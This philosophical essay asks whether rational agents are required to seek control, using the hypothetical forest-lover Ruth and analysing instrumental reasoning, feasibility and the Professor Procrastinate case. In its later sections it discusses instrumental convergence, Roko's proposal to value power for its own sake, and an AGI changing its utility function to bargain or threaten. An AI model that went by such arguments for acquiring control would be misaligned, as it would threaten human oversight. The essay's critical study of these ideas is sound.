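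But *seeking* control is different from having it, and almost anyone can seek it. Ruth could found a political party tomorrow. If she intends to save the forests, believes that they will survive only if she now intends to make a bid for control, and thinks the bid has a one in a hundred chance of success, then she meets all of Kant's conditions with respect to the bid. What rationality then requires of her depends on how one reads the principle.

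### Giving up the end instead

Let E be saving the forests and M be making the bid. The principle has a narrow-scope reading and a wide-scope reading:

- Narrow: if Ruth intends E and believes that she will achieve E only if she intends M, then rationality requires (that she intend M).
- Wide: rationality requires (that, if Ruth intends E and believes that she will achieve E only if she intends M, then she intend M).

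The two readings differ only in where the brackets go, but this makes a large difference to what rationality requires of Ruth. On the narrow reading, given that she intends to save the forests and believes the bid is necessary, rationality requires her to intend the bid. On the wide reading, it requires her not to combine that intention and belief with a failure to intend the bid. She can meet this requirement by intending the bid, by ceasing to intend to save the forests, or by ceasing to believe that the bid is necessary.

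The main argument for the wide reading is an objection called bootstrapping. Suppose a politician intends to stay in power and believes he can do so only if he intends to kill his rival. If rationality requires him to intend the killing, and if people ought to do what rationality requires, then he ought to intend it. *A Problem for the Unity of Normativity* gives a similar case, in which someone wants to poison a rich aunt and therefore, supposedly, ought to give her cyanide. Broome credits Michael Bratman with the point that nobody can bootstrap a reason into existence by adopting an end. According to *Intention and Prediction in Means End Reasoning* (2020), the problem is that people could create reasons to do things they had no reason to do before, simply by an act of will. Someone who decided to have every house on Earth painted yellow would then have a reason to conquer the world.

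On the wide reading, the politician can give up the intention to stay in power, so it doesn't follow that he ought to intend the murder. Ruth can likewise give up her intention to *secure* the forests' survival. She loses only that plan, and can still love the forests, value them for their own sake and buy another valley.

Raz doesn't think this solves the problem. Suppose Ruth has a reason to do one of two things, either give up her end or make the bid. Making the bid would satisfy that reason, so he infers that she has a reason to make it, and an equal reason to give up her end. She therefore still has a bootstrapped reason to make the bid. He concludes that people have no reason to be coherent as such.

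Broome denies that a reason to achieve an end is also a reason to take any means that would achieve it. If you have reason to avoid being hungry this afternoon, eating the lunch in front of you would work, and so would killing yourself, but it doesn't follow that you have any reason to kill yourself. He also compares Raz's argument with a recognised fallacy about necessity. Necessarily, if Ruth owns two valleys, she owns at least one. But from the fact that she owns two, it doesn't follow that she necessarily owns one, because she might never have bought any.

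Broome seems to be right about this, though the lunch example isn't decisive. Some philosophers think that the reason in that example, like the reason to kill the old don, exists but is vastly outweighed. If they are right, a bootstrapped reason to seek control could also exist but be vastly outweighed.

The wide reading has more trouble with an agent that cannot give up its end. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Problems for Wide-Scoping*, the politician can change neither his intention to stay in power nor his belief that this requires murder. He can then be coherent only by intending the murder. If he ought to be coherent, and people ought to take every necessary means to what they ought to do, then he ought to intend the murder after all. The same reasoning would apply to Ruth if she could not stop intending to save the forests.

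Bratman replies that our reason to be coherent comes from our reason to govern ourselves, and a person who cannot revise an end isn't governing himself in that matter. This is not fully convincing, since someone might deliberate carefully and adopt the means to an end without ever discovering that he could not revise it. But there are other grounds for doubting that people ought to take every necessary means to what they ought to do. Professor Procrastinate ought to review a certain book, and accepting the commission is a necessary means to reviewing it. If he accepts, however, he almost certainly won't write the review, so it is far from clear that he ought to accept. Like his acceptance, Ruth's bid is necessary for success but very unlikely to lead to it.

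Another complaint about the wide reading is that it treats all ways of becoming coherent alike. If Ruth dislikes the idea of ruling and talks herself into believing that reserves will be enough, she becomes coherent through wishful thinking. She can fairly be criticized for that, but the criticism doesn't apply to someone who gives up the end after considering what the bid would involve.

Broome also leaves open whether we always have a reason to do what rationality requires. Grammar, law and convention have requirements too. Convention requires us to shake hands with the right hand, for example, but whether we always have a reason to do so is a separate question. Broome once wrote as if rationality always gave us reasons, later decided that he had been careless, and by 2005 knew of no convincing argument either way. So even an agent whose attitudes did require it to seek control might sensibly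 ask why it should be coherent in this case.

### Why the principle binds at all

Korsgaard argues that intending an end already commits an agent to taking the means. She writes, "To will an end is to give oneself a law." If Ruth intends to save the forests and then does nothing that would save them, she falls short of a standard she set for herself, and no one else needs to supply one.

This fits Ruth well, but not everybody. People sometimes pursue an end in which they see nothing good, such as watching another hour of a television programme they despise. They can pursue it competently or incompetently, yet they don't seem to have given themselves any law. Korsgaard also argues that a person who always lets timidity, idleness or depression derail her never wills anything, and so doesn't exist as an agent. Critics reply that this gives her a reason not to fail too often, but doesn't show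 what is wrong with failing once. Ruth could hesitate, miss a chance to seek control, and still be as much an agent as before.

Korsgaard's account makes it harder to argue that agents are required to seek control because control is useful. In *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason* she argues that the principle of taking the means to our ends cannot stand alone, because unless other principles direct us to adopt certain ends, nothing requires us to take the means to them. Instrumental convergence is supposed to hold whatever an agent's ends are. If she is right, a requirement to seek control would apply only to an agent with good grounds for an end that needs control, and a theorem about possible utility functions doesn't show that an agent has such grounds.

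### Reasons for means that merely help

Control is usually a helpful means but seldom an indispensable one, so Kant's principle doesn't apply to most of the cases that matter. Raz offers a principle that does. When a person has an undefeated reason to do something, meaning one that competing reasons don't beat, she has reason to carry out any one of the plans that would make it possible, but only one. If Raz has reason to be in Oxford, he has reason to drive, take the train, take the bus or get a lift from a friend, but not to do all of them.

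These reasons come from the value of what the plan would achieve, whether or not the agent has adopted it as an end. Raz imagines Annabel, who cares only about her career and has a two-year-old to look after. She has reason to feed the child, and therefore to buy food, even though feeding him is not one of her aims. But a would-be murderer's plan gives him no reason to buy poison. Similarly, a man who is bored by trees may have as much reason as Ruth to help the forests, while a tyrant's desire to be feared gives him no reason to seek control.

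If the forests are worth saving, Ruth may have a reason to seek control, but under the principle that reason depends on several conditions. The plan must be feasible and have a reasonable chance of working. If the plan has drawbacks of its own, there is less reason to pursue it than to pursue the end it serves. Ruth also has reason to take the steps in a plan only if she has adopted that plan. Once she has settled on nature reserves, saving the forests gives her no reason to start recruiting generals.

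Raz also has an example that supports seeking power in general. Betty moves to a large city because it has far more cultural life than the alternative, a smaller town, although modern dance is the only part of it she regularly follows. Her choice makes sense because, Raz thinks, everyone has reason to be in a position to do worthwhile things they haven't yet decided to do. This is close to the argument that more options are better. But this reason only makes Betty's choice intelligible, and she would have been no less rational if she had stayed in the smaller town.

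In the abstract of his *Instrumental Reasons* (2018) on PhilArchive, Niko Kolodny likewise rejects the focus on necessary or sufficient means. He holds that reasons pass from an end to whatever makes the end more probable. Suppose the strength of the reason is proportional to the increase in probability. A bid with one chance in a hundred raises the forests' chance of survival by 0.007 and reserves raise it by 0.20, so Ruth's reason to buy reserves is nearly 29 times as strong. If she would otherwise build reserves, switching to the bid lowers the forests' chance from 0.50 to 0.307, so the bid isn't a means to saving them at all.

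Without some such condition, a reason to do one thing would yield a reason to do anything. Suppose a reason for an end is always some reason for any necessary means and for any sufficient means. Ruth has reason to save the forests. To save them, she must do at least one of two things, save the forests or rule the world, so she has reason to do at least one of them. Ruling the world is sufficient for that, so she has reason to rule the world. The same steps would give her a reason to do anything else.

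Long chains of means can also defeat the end they were meant to serve. Suppose Kenny needs to bake a loaf and a cake for a display about Marie Antoinette. A giant loaf would count as the loaf, but it would use up all the flour and leave none for the cake. Control is usually several steps away from what an agent wants. Ruth needs control to save the forests, money to win control, and perhaps timber to raise the money. Each step would serve the next, but cutting down the forests for timber would destroy what she cares about.

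Raz and Kolodny still have to explain why the man on the windowsill seems irrational. Raz's explanation is that he isn't functioning well as an agent. Raz gives the example of a woman who has resolved to buy a car and knows that she can't buy it without making an offer, but never intends to make one. She is functioning badly whether or not she should have the car. The same would be true of a would-be conqueror who kept putting off his coup, even if the delay was good for everyone else. Kolodny holds that when we call people irrational for ignoring the means to their ends, we are pointing out that by their own judgement something in their attitudes should change. A person criticized in this way for not seeking control can reply that she should give up her plan to do something only a world ruler could do.

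### When the best option is the required one

*Rational Powers in Action II* calls any theory with a principle like Kant's at its centre a "classic" conception of instrumental rationality. Expected-utility theory, the most influential modern alternative, ranks all of an agent's options and requires the agent to choose the best, or one of the best if several tie. A means only has to belong to the option with the highest expected utility, even if it isn't indispensable.

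Under this theory, the correct act on a given occasion is also the required one. Ruth must bid for control if her chance of winning it is above her break-even figure of about 29 per cent, and must not if it is below. So an argument that seeking control is somebody's best course is also an argument that declining would be irrational.

Even so, the theory requires less of Ruth than this suggests. The standard version uses utilities to summarise an agent's preferences, and requires only that those preferences be consistent. Suppose Ruth would rather buy reserves than make the bid at 40 per cent. We can call her irrational only if her other preferences show that she cares about nothing except the forests' chances. If she also dislikes the thought of ruling, buying reserves may be her best option. But a person could explain away any inconsistency by inventing a preference afterwards, so Ruth's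 dislike of ruling has to show up in other choices too, for example in whether she would turn down the chair of the parish council.

### Good enough, and hard to compare

Some philosophers deny that rationality requires choosing the best option. In the 1950s the economist Herbert Simon introduced the word "satisficing" for choosing an option that is good enough, and the philosopher Michael Slote later argued that a person may rationally do this even when she knows that something better is available. A defender of expected utility can agree with Ruth if she stops looking for better options because searching takes time and money, since the calculation can include both. But he and Slote disagree about whether she may choose the reserves because 0.50 is enough, when she has a 40 per cent chance of winning control and knows that the bid would give the forests an expected 0.58.

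Critics ask how she could defend preferring the smaller number, which does look perverse if the forests are all that matters to her and the bid has no drawback that the figures leave out. She can answer that rationality doesn't require a person to get the most out of every situation, and that someone who has done a lot for a cause may stop there. This is plausible for ordinary ambitions, such as earning more money or winning more tournaments.

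Satisficing may still require her to make the bid, depending on what counts as enough. If a 0.45 chance would satisfy her, she may choose either option. If nothing below 0.55 would satisfy her, only the bid is acceptable, so she must make it. Satisficing could therefore require an agent to seek control when its alternatives are all terrible. The theory also doesn't determine the threshold, and an agent with very large ambitions may set it very high.

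A stronger reply is that some values cannot be fully ranked. Expected-utility theory normally assumes completeness, which means that an agent comparing any two options either prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them. Raz thinks that we often face options where the case for one is neither better nor worse than the case for another, and that our choices then show our tastes.

Suppose the bid would end most of Ruth's friendships. To put this loss on the same scale as the forests, she has to decide what increase in their chances would make up for it. She might find that any figure from 0.02 to 0.20 seems reasonable and that no figure within the range seems more accurate than the others. At 40 per cent the bid gains 0.08 for the forests, which is enough on some of these figures and too little on others, so neither option comes out ahead. This isn't indifference. If the two were exactly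 equal, a slight improvement in one would settle the matter, but raising her odds to 41 per cent increases the gain only to 0.087 and leaves her where she was. The range has limits, though:

| Chance that the bid succeeds | What Ruth may choose |
|---|---|
| Below about 31 per cent | Only the reserves |
| From about 31 to 57 per cent | Either |
| Above about 57 per cent | Only the bid |

Defenders of completeness object that someone with incomplete preferences can end up worse off through a series of choices that each seem permissible. Ruth might swap a bid at 41 per cent for reserves, then swap the reserves for a bid at 40 per cent, which is plainly worse than the bid she started with. The natural reply is that she should remember what she gave up and refuse the last swap. She then has to do more than compare two options at a time, but that seems reasonable to expect of someone choosing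 between a quiet life and ruling the world.

### Whether any requirement lasts

A standing requirement to seek control would have to hold even as an agent's prospects, alternatives and plans changed. Expected-utility theory comes nearest to providing one, but its only lasting requirement is that the agent take the best option available. Suppose an agent without scruples can expect 5 per cent of the world's resources if it fights a war for control and 1 per cent if it doesn't. Under the theory, the agent must fight today, and must still fight tomorrow if nothing changes. But if someone offers it a guaranteed 6 per cent tomorrow, it must accept the offer and call off the war.

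Kant's principle could produce a more durable requirement to seek control, but only for an unusual agent. The agent would have to intend an end that it could never give up, believe at every moment that only seeking control would achieve that end, and continue to have some chance of success. Even then, the requirement would follow only on the narrow reading, or on the wide reading with an extra principle that the Professor Procrastinate case makes doubtful. The argument would depend mostly on the unalterable end, which is a peculiar thing to include in a description of a rational agent, since rational agents can normally reconsider their ends.

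A much weaker standing requirement is easier to defend. Raz describes rational agents as open to reasons they haven't considered, and someone who cares how the world goes shouldn't ignore a real chance of influence merely because she hadn't thought of it. Ruth could meet that requirement by thinking hard about control for an afternoon and then going back to her reserves.

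## What an agent values and what it can achieve

Suppose Ruth concludes that she shouldn't try to control the world. She may think that a world under her control would be no better by her own standards, or that it would be much better but she could never bring it about. Her view of whether it would be better is a ranking of possible worlds, which would stand even if nobody could reach any of them. Her view of whether she could bring it about is a feasibility judgement, which concerns the actions available to her and how likely each one is to succeed.

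People who decline for these different reasons can behave in the same way. Ines, for example, is a general who loves the forests as much as Ruth does and has a 90 per cent chance of winning control. But she hates the idea of ruling people so much that she values a world with safe forests under her own command at only 0.40. Both women value doing nothing, or failing in a bid, at 0.30.

| | Ruth | Ines |
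|---|---|---|
| Value of having control | 1 | 0.40 |
| Chance of winning it | 0.01 | 0.90 |
| Expected value of a bid | 0.31 | 0.39 |
| Value of buying reserves | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Best choice now | Reserves | Reserves |
| Best choice if a bid were certain to succeed | Bid | Reserves |

Both women buy reserves, but the offer of an invincible army would change Ruth's mind but not Ines's. This difference should matter to a neighbouring government, because Ruth will hold back only while her chances of success are poor.

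To decide what to do, an agent must judge both which outcomes are better and which it can bring about. Ruth may think the best world is one in which nobody ever felled an old forest, but nothing she can do now would bring it about, so this part of her ranking does not help her choose an action. A list of the actions open to her is not enough either, because it includes burning the forests down, and being able to do that gives her no reason to do it.

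### Wishing and choosing

Aristotle draws a similar distinction between wish and choice in *The Nicomachean Ethics*. A person can sensibly wish for things they can do nothing about, such as immortality or a certain athlete winning a competition. But people choose only what they think their own efforts could bring about, so anyone who claimed to have chosen something impossible would seem silly. Wish also has more to do with the goal and choice with the means, as when people wish to be healthy and choose the actions that will make them so.

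Aristotle defines choice as "deliberate desire of things in our own power". A person stops asking how to act once he has traced the question back to something he can do himself. Ruth wishes for the forests to be safe, and a new law would protect them. The law needs votes, the votes need a campaign, and the campaign needs a phone call she can make tomorrow morning. If every way of gaining control of the world requires something she cannot do, she can still wish for control but has nothing to choose.

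Aristotle's phrase, like Kant's about means within an agent's power, sounds all-or-nothing, but Ruth has one chance in a hundred. She can choose only whether to try, and whether trying would be a good choice depends on the break-even chance.

### Sour grapes

In the fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. The social theorist Jon Elster, in his book *Sour Grapes* (1983), calls this adaptive preference formation. The fox's preferences change because he can't have the grapes, though he has learned nothing new about them. He doesn't choose this change or notice it. Ruth would be doing the same if she heard her odds and began to feel that nobody who really loved forests would want control anyway.

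Elster contrasts this with deliberately changing one's own desires, as the Stoics recommended. Someone who will never own a vineyard can train himself to enjoy bread and cheese without telling himself that grapes are sour. Changing one's preferences through learning differs from both. A woman who moves to a city and comes to love it won't necessarily prefer the village again when she can go back, whereas the fox would probably find the grapes sweet if he could reach them.

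Ruth does none of these things when she sensibly drops a plan. She stops working towards control but still thinks the forests would be safer under it. She may be sorry that she can't get it, and she would reconsider if her chance rose to 40 per cent. If sour grapes had lowered the value she gave to control from 1 to 0.40, a bid at those odds would be worth only 0.34, less than the reserves, and she would turn down an opportunity that was better by her original values. People sometimes make the opposite mistake and want a thing more because they can't have it.

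An embittered Ruth would look very much like Ines, who really does dislike ruling. One way to tell them apart is to check whether they turned down smaller amounts of power that they could have had. If Ines has repeatedly turned down promotions that would have put more soldiers under her command, her dislike of command probably doesn't come from being unable to get it. It is easy to accuse anyone who doesn't want power of sour grapes, so the accusation needs evidence of this sort. Sour grapes might also explain why most people in the surveys said that a modest fortune would be enough in an ideal life, since few participants had any prospect of a larger one.

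### What counts as feasible

Ruth's control of the world can be feasible on one account of feasibility and infeasible on another, even when everyone agrees about her chances. Gilabert and Lawford-Smith, in *Political Feasibility*, begin with the rough idea that a state of affairs is feasible if we could actually bring it about. Lawford-Smith, in *Understanding Political Feasibility*, develops this into a strict definition and a graded one. In the strict sense, an outcome O is feasible if and only if some agent has an available action A that gives it a chance:

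P(O | A) > 0 for at least one action A.

An outcome fails this test only if a "hard constraint" rules it out. The laws of logic and of nature are permanent hard constraints, while the absolute limit of a budget is a temporary one. In the graded sense, an outcome is as feasible as the best available action makes it:

feasibility of O = P(O | the action that gives O its best chance).

"Soft constraints" such as economic systems, political institutions and religious beliefs lower this probability without reducing it to zero.

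In Lawford-Smith's example, somebody has to pick all the grapes in a vineyard before they go bad. A union of fruit pickers would almost certainly manage it, while one person working alone has hardly any chance. If that chance is above zero, the strict test counts both cases as feasible, and only the graded measure distinguishes them. She considers the graded measure more useful because the strict test rules out little. The strict test has to be easy to pass, or it would rule out very good outcomes too early.

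Control of the world passes the strict test for Ruth but scores 0.01 on the graded measure. The survival of the forests scores 0.50, because buying reserves is the best way to secure it. So someone who says the forests are doomed because nobody could control the world has assessed the feasibility of controlling the world rather than that of the forests surviving.

Feasibility also depends on the time frame. Lawford-Smith can't speak Portuguese now, but she can learn it by taking a class. Ruth has no army today, but she might be able to build one over twenty years. Feasibility also depends on who is acting. In Lawford-Smith's example, Kim Jong-un could easily lift North Korea's restrictions on leaving, whereas it is much less feasible for Australia to take in North Korean immigrants. Other people's motivation is part of an agent's circumstances, but Lawford-Smith leaves out the agent's own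 motivation, because otherwise people could escape their obligations by being unwilling to meet them. So the feasibility of control for Ruth depends on whether soldiers would follow her, but not on her distaste for giving orders.

Southwood's *The feasibility issue* reviews several rival accounts of feasibility. According to one, an outcome is infeasible if nobody could achieve it without undue costs. Southwood objects that being extremely costly is not the same as being infeasible. Another account equates feasibility with the probability that the agent will act. But Australia could easily invade the tiny island state of Tuvalu, even though it almost certainly won't.

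Southwood and Geoffrey Brennan had earlier proposed that an outcome is feasible for an agent who would be reasonably likely to achieve it if she tried. Ruth would have only a one per cent chance of controlling the world, so control is infeasible for her by that standard, although it is feasible in Lawford-Smith's strict sense. Her friends would learn more from that probability than from either label.

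People also misjudge feasibility, sometimes because of their values. Southwood points out that they often call a proposal infeasible because they think it is unlikely or wrong, or because they have assessed a different proposal. For example, they may conclude that a carbon-neutral economy is infeasible when they have only considered one without higher petrol prices. Someone who says that nobody could control the world may likewise believe only that nobody will, that nobody should, or that nobody could do it without a terrible war.

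### Being unable and being unwilling

An agent may also say "I couldn't" when she means that she could never bring herself to do something. In *Human Nature and the Limits (If Any) of Political Philosophy* (2011), Estlund argues that this is different from being unable to do it. On his definition, a person is able to do something if she would tend to succeed by trying and not giving up. He could possibly draw the jack of hearts from a shuffled pack, but he isn't able to in this sense, because trying doesn't tend to work. In *Precis of Utopophobia* (2020), he adds that he will never dance like a chicken during a lecture, although he easily could.

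Ruth's taking control of the world is like drawing the jack of hearts from a shuffled deck, except that her odds are about half as good. Ines is able to take control, since she would probably succeed if she tried. If she says that she could never do such a thing, she means that she is unwilling to do it.

Estlund's main example is Bill, who dumps his household rubbish by the side of the road. Bill can't bring himself to take it to the dump, though he wishes he had more willpower. The cause is extreme selfishness, not a phobia or compulsion. Hardly anyone would say that this frees him from the duty to stop. Estlund then imagines a queue of people behind Bill, each with the same excuse. The excuse doesn't improve as the queue gets longer, even if it includes every human being.

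Ines and Bill both can't bring themselves to act, but for opposite reasons. Ines can't bring herself to seize power because of what she values, while Bill's selfishness stops him from doing what he knows he should. Her "I can't" describes how she ranks worlds, but his describes neither his ranking nor his abilities.

Being unable to try does sometimes seem to make an act infeasible. Southwood imagines that the champion swimmer Michael Phelps has a pathological fear of jellyfish and so can't bring himself to rescue someone drowning among harmless ones. Phelps would succeed if he tried, yet many people would say that the rescue isn't feasible for him. Estlund sets such clinical cases aside, but his claim about ordinary motives is still controversial. In *Reply to Wiens* (2015), Estlund defends it against the philosopher David Wiens. Southwood argues in another paper that Estlund's original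 argument fails but that a better one can be built from it.

### What "ought implies can" cancels

The difference between inability and unwillingness matters because many philosophers accept that "ought" implies "can", meaning that a person ought to do something only if she can do it. On this view, if Ruth can't control the world, she has no duty to.

The principle doesn't change Ruth's ranking of worlds. Nobody can now rescue the people who died of smallpox in the eighteenth century, but it would still have been better if they had lived. The principle also doesn't cancel a duty to *try*, if Ruth has one, because she can try whatever her chances are. Such a duty would need other grounds, and a one per cent chance of success might make the attempt foolish. Nor does the principle work in reverse, so Ines's ability to seize control doesn't create a duty to do it.

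There is also a dispute about whether a demand still applies to people who make themselves unable to meet it. Suppose a man borrows a first edition of Newton's *Principia* and deliberately burns it. He can no longer return the book, but it seems too lenient to drop the demand altogether. Southwood suggests that demands have more than one use. This one can't help the man decide what to do, but other people may still use it to hold him to account. Similarly, a minister who signs away her power over the forests can't protect them afterwards, but people can still blame her for the logging.

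### When an agent would misuse control

Sometimes an agent values an outcome and could bring it about, but would not follow through. Professor Procrastinate is the standard example. The philosopher Holly Smith published the original version in 1978, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019) describes it in detail. A graduate student's paper needs comments before a job talk. If the professor agrees to review it and does, the student will get a first-rate job. If he declines, the student will get mediocre comments from someone else and a second-rate job. If he agrees and then doesn't review it, the student will get no job. He is able to write the review, but if he agreed, he would freely choose not to.

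"Actualists" hold that he ought to decline, because declining would actually lead to a better outcome than agreeing. "Possibilists" hold that he ought to agree, because agreeing is part of the best series of actions he can perform, whether or not he would perform the rest of it.

Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter defended actualism in 1986, although they saw that it had an odd consequence. The professor ought to say no, and he also ought to say yes and then write, but he can't do both. Their reply, quoted in the blog post *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009), is that he could still do everything he ought. He ought to say no only because he wouldn't write, so if he did say yes and write, he would have no duty to say no. *The Stakes of the Actualism-Possibilism Dispute* (2009) quotes their further point that the right set of options to compare depends on the exact question,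 so "Should he say yes?" and "Should he say yes and write?" require different comparisons.

Estlund takes no side between actualists and possibilists, but he agrees that a duty to do two things together need not include a duty to do one of them. Having steak and steak sauce can be good even if having steak sauce is not. He applies this to whole societies. Suppose justice requires a system in which everyone earns as much as they can, knowing that taxes will make all incomes equal. If people wouldn't work hard under it, building it would be a bad proposal, but it could still be true that society ought to both build and comply with it.

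Now suppose somebody offers Ruth control of the world at no risk. She could use it only to protect the forests, which would be worth 1. But she would in fact grow suspicious of her opponents and start selling timber to pay for more guards, and the result would be worth 0.20. Declining and buying reserves is worth 0.50. A possibilist would tell her to accept and rule well, and an actualist would tell her to decline. If she isn't sure what she would do, let q be the probability that she would misuse control. Accepting then has an expected value of

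(1 − q) × 1 + q × 0.20 = 1 − 0.80q,

which is higher than 0.50 only if q is below 62.5 per cent.

When Ruth declines on these grounds, she is predicting what she would freely do, not claiming that she couldn't rule well or that good rule would be undesirable. Lawford-Smith leaves an agent's own motivation out of judgments of feasibility, so good rule seems feasible for Ruth. But other people's motivation counts, and there is a case for treating the Ruth of ten years from now as another person for this purpose, since today's Ruth can't make the later Ruth's decisions.

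Possibilists complain that actualism excuses people because of their own faults, so that a lazy professor gets out of work by being lazy. Southwood notes that an editor may reasonably avoid sending a paper to Procrastinate, but that it is different for Procrastinate to turn it down himself because he won't finish in time. The complaint is fair in the professor's case, and it has some force against Ruth, who ought to work on her character as well as decline control of the world. But it is a weak reason for her to accept. A professor who knows his habits can ask a colleague to hold him to a deadline. Ruth would need somebody with the power to stop her, and if such a person existed, she would no longer control the world. Since she can't have both control and that safeguard, it seems right for her to take her predictable failures into account, as an actualist would.

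### If success were certain and free

We can find out which judgement lies behind a refusal by supposing that the agent would certainly succeed and would lose nothing by trying, and asking whether she would accept. Ruth would accept if she set aside her doubts about her own character, but Ines would still refuse. Similarly, Thorstad would refuse to rob a bank even if he could get away with it. He thinks that most normal people, apart from any fear of failure, "count the prospect of world domination as rather unappealing".

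If Thorstad is right, most people are more like Ines than like Ruth. He offers no survey to support the remark, and people may dislike the idea of ruling the world partly because almost nobody has a realistic chance of doing it. But the remark is plausible, since plenty of people avoid becoming head of department even though they could get the job.

An agent who cares only about outcomes and doesn't mind being in charge can't lose from free and certain control, so an agent who refuses it must object to something about having it or getting it. Acceptance reveals much less, because even a slight use for control is enough reason to accept. Tom might accept control even if it improved his position by only about 1 per cent, so it is more useful to ask how much he would give up to get it. Ruth would give up anything worth less than 0.50, because control is worth 1 to her and the reserves are worth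 0.50.

The result also depends on what "free" includes:

| Reason for refusing | If success were certain | If it were also free |
|---|---|---|
| I would probably fail | Disappears | Disappears |
| It would take ten years of my life | Remains | Disappears |
| I would have to shoot people | Remains | Disappears |
| I would turn into a tyrant | Remains | Unclear |
| Nobody agreed to let me rule them | Remains | Unclear |
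| I don't want to rule anybody | Remains | Remains |

Thorstad's bank example removes only the danger of getting caught. The money still belongs to other people, so his refusal shows that he has scruples about taking it. If the money instead appeared in his account and nobody lost any, he might well accept it, but that would reveal nothing about his attitude to robbery.

Character is easy to overlook in the same way. A person who defeats every rival may have to spend years lying to allies and threatening opponents, which is likely to change her. When Ruth imagines getting control at the push of a button, she imagines having it as she is now. Her answer may be a poor guide to whether she should want control to go to the person she would have become by winning it.

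Legitimacy raises a similar difficulty, because pushing the button would give Ruth authority over eight billion people who never agreed to it. Someone who says that pushing it has no downside has either ignored this objection or assumed that it has no weight. If we add that everyone has consented, Ruth would be accepting something more like an election victory, and her accepting that would not imply that she would also agree to rule people who object.

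It is therefore better to remove the obstacles one at a time. Suppose Ruth has always said that she doesn't seek control because she would fail. We first make success certain but keep the war she would have to fight, and she still refuses. When we remove the war as well, she accepts. If the odds had been her only objection, she would have accepted at the first step, despite the war. So she had two reasons, either of which was enough to stop her, and she had mentioned only the odds.

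## Whether a means to every end becomes an end

Ruth would accept control only to help the forests. A few writers have proposed that if power is useful for nearly every aim, agents should value it for its own sake. Anyone who accepted this would have a reason to seek control even if it served none of their other aims.

### Three proposals

In 2008 a blogger who wrote as Roko proposed that people adopt as terminal values whatever nearly all agents would pursue as a means. He called these "universal instrumental values", and creativity was one of his examples. He wanted to formalise transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to outgrow their biological limits. He also thought his values more objective than the traditional lists of goods, such as health, pleasure and knowledge. His argument runs roughly as follows:

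1. Some things are useful to nearly every agent, whatever it wants.
2. Their usefulness therefore doesn't depend on any one agent's tastes.
3. Values that don't depend on anyone's tastes have a better claim to be terminal values than those that do.
4. So agents should value these things for their own sake.

The first step is the claim that Omohundro and Bostrom defended, but neither of them drew Roko's conclusion from it.

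Richard Hollerith, who had worked on similar ideas for longer, called his version "goal system zero". An agent with this system makes the process that carries out its goals more secure, probably by sending machines away from Earth at close to the speed of light, and improves its model of reality, chiefly through physics and cosmology. One admirer argued for it by elimination, saying that human goals seem a poor guide to the long term. If people wanted only happiness, they should be glad to have their brains locked into a permanently happy state, but hardly anyone wants that. This reluctance shows that people want more than happiness, but not that they would be better off wanting only security and physics.

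Tim Tyler's version, which he called "God's utility function", is mainly a prediction. He expected agents that are serious about long-term goals to take control of a great deal of space and resources before doing much else, to avoid fates such as being eaten by aliens. An agent could escape this tendency by discounting the future or accepting constraints, but it would then be less likely to achieve its long-term goals. Tyler thought that turning these means into ends was the less sensible part of Roko's proposal.

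### Driving with no destination

In his reply to Roko, *Invisible Frameworks* (2008), Yudkowsky pointed out that no action suits every possible mind, because for any button there could be a mind that wants only to leave it alone. Someone who assigned a weight to each possible mind could probably find buttons that most minds would press, such as one that gives the presser free energy. But the result would depend on the weights and on how actions are sorted into kinds. Turner and colleagues' theorems depend on a similar choice, which is to count every shuffle of the rewards equally.

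Yudkowsky mainly objects to the conclusion. Driving helps people to buy chocolate, attend dinner parties and even build more cars, and almost every agent needs to travel at some point. If that were a reason to value driving for its own sake, people should drive around with no destination. He suspected that Roko had overlooked such examples because he considered only means that humans already find attractive. One commenter suggested a nastier example, destroying every agent with different aims, which would help with a great many goals. Another answered that agents rarely try this because it takes so many resources. That is true, but it is a strange defence of a moral theory, because the theory would still recommend extermination whenever it took few resources.

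Yudkowsky also says that promoting a means in this way counts expected utility twice. Suppose Ruth has a 25 per cent chance of winning control. A bid for control then gives the forests a 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.30 = 0.475 chance of survival, so she should buy reserves, which give them a 0.50 chance. If she adds 0.20 to the value of having control because it is so useful, the bid's value rises to 0.25 × 1.20 + 0.75 × 0.30 = 0.525, and she chooses it. But the original figures already included everything control could do for the forests, so she has counted that benefit twice and chosen the plan that makes them less likely to survive.

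Finally, Yudkowsky argues that people always judge a change of values by values they already have. He imagines creatures called Pebblesorters, who care only whether the number of pebbles in a heap is prime. If someone points out that 91 is 13 times 7, a Pebblesorter will stop wanting heaps of 91, while a human will wonder why it matters. Similarly, learning that most agents would find something useful moves Roko because he already cares about universality, but it wouldn't move an agent that wants paperclips.

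Roko complained that this set an impossible standard, since nothing could persuade every possible mind. Anyone can write a program that answers "I disagree" to everything. He has a point, because the same objection would apply even to good arguments about values. But the driving example and the double counting defeat the proposal without relying on that standard. Roko later accepted most of the criticism. He agreed that a liking for universal values is a preference that people can reject, and said he had never meant to build such values into an AI.

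### Changing one's values on purpose

An agent can sometimes serve its present values better by replacing them. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, suggest that a machine with general intelligence might change its utility function to bargain, make promises, threaten others or resist blackmail more effectively. Other agents would need to observe the utility function at least partly, since a secret change would not influence them. The machine's intelligence would influence which changes it made, so its goals would not be independent of its intelligence, contrary to the orthogonality thesis.

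An agent might therefore make itself love power so that its rivals would believe it would never back down. But if Ruth's neighbours could see that she loved power for its own sake, they would have good reason to unite against her, and she might do better to make herself visibly dislike it. In both cases she would be changing herself to benefit the forests.

Ruth might also value power for its own sake out of convenience. If power served the forests in every situation she would ever meet, she could value it directly and make the same choices with less thought. *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* warns that people notice one thing is usually good because it brings about another, and then feel committed to it even when it doesn't. People can open car doors to get into a car without valuing the opening for its own sake. In the same way, a creature designed only to spread its genes could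 eat for that purpose, though some imagine it would starve unless it also valued eating for its own sake. Ruth's shortcut would fail whenever gaining power meant harming the forests, and she would no longer have a reason to notice.

### Whose power it is

Carl Shulman raised a different objection in the comments on Roko's blog. Suppose one agent wants as much pleasure and as little suffering as possible, and another wants the reverse. Both could use more resources and better technology, but each wants these only for agents that share its aims. Either might prefer everyone to have less of both, if that better served its aims. Kant tells a joke with the same structure in the *Critique of Practical Reason* (1788). King Francis I and his rival, the Emperor Charles V, both wanted Milan, and Francis is supposed to have said that what his brother Charles wanted, he wanted too.

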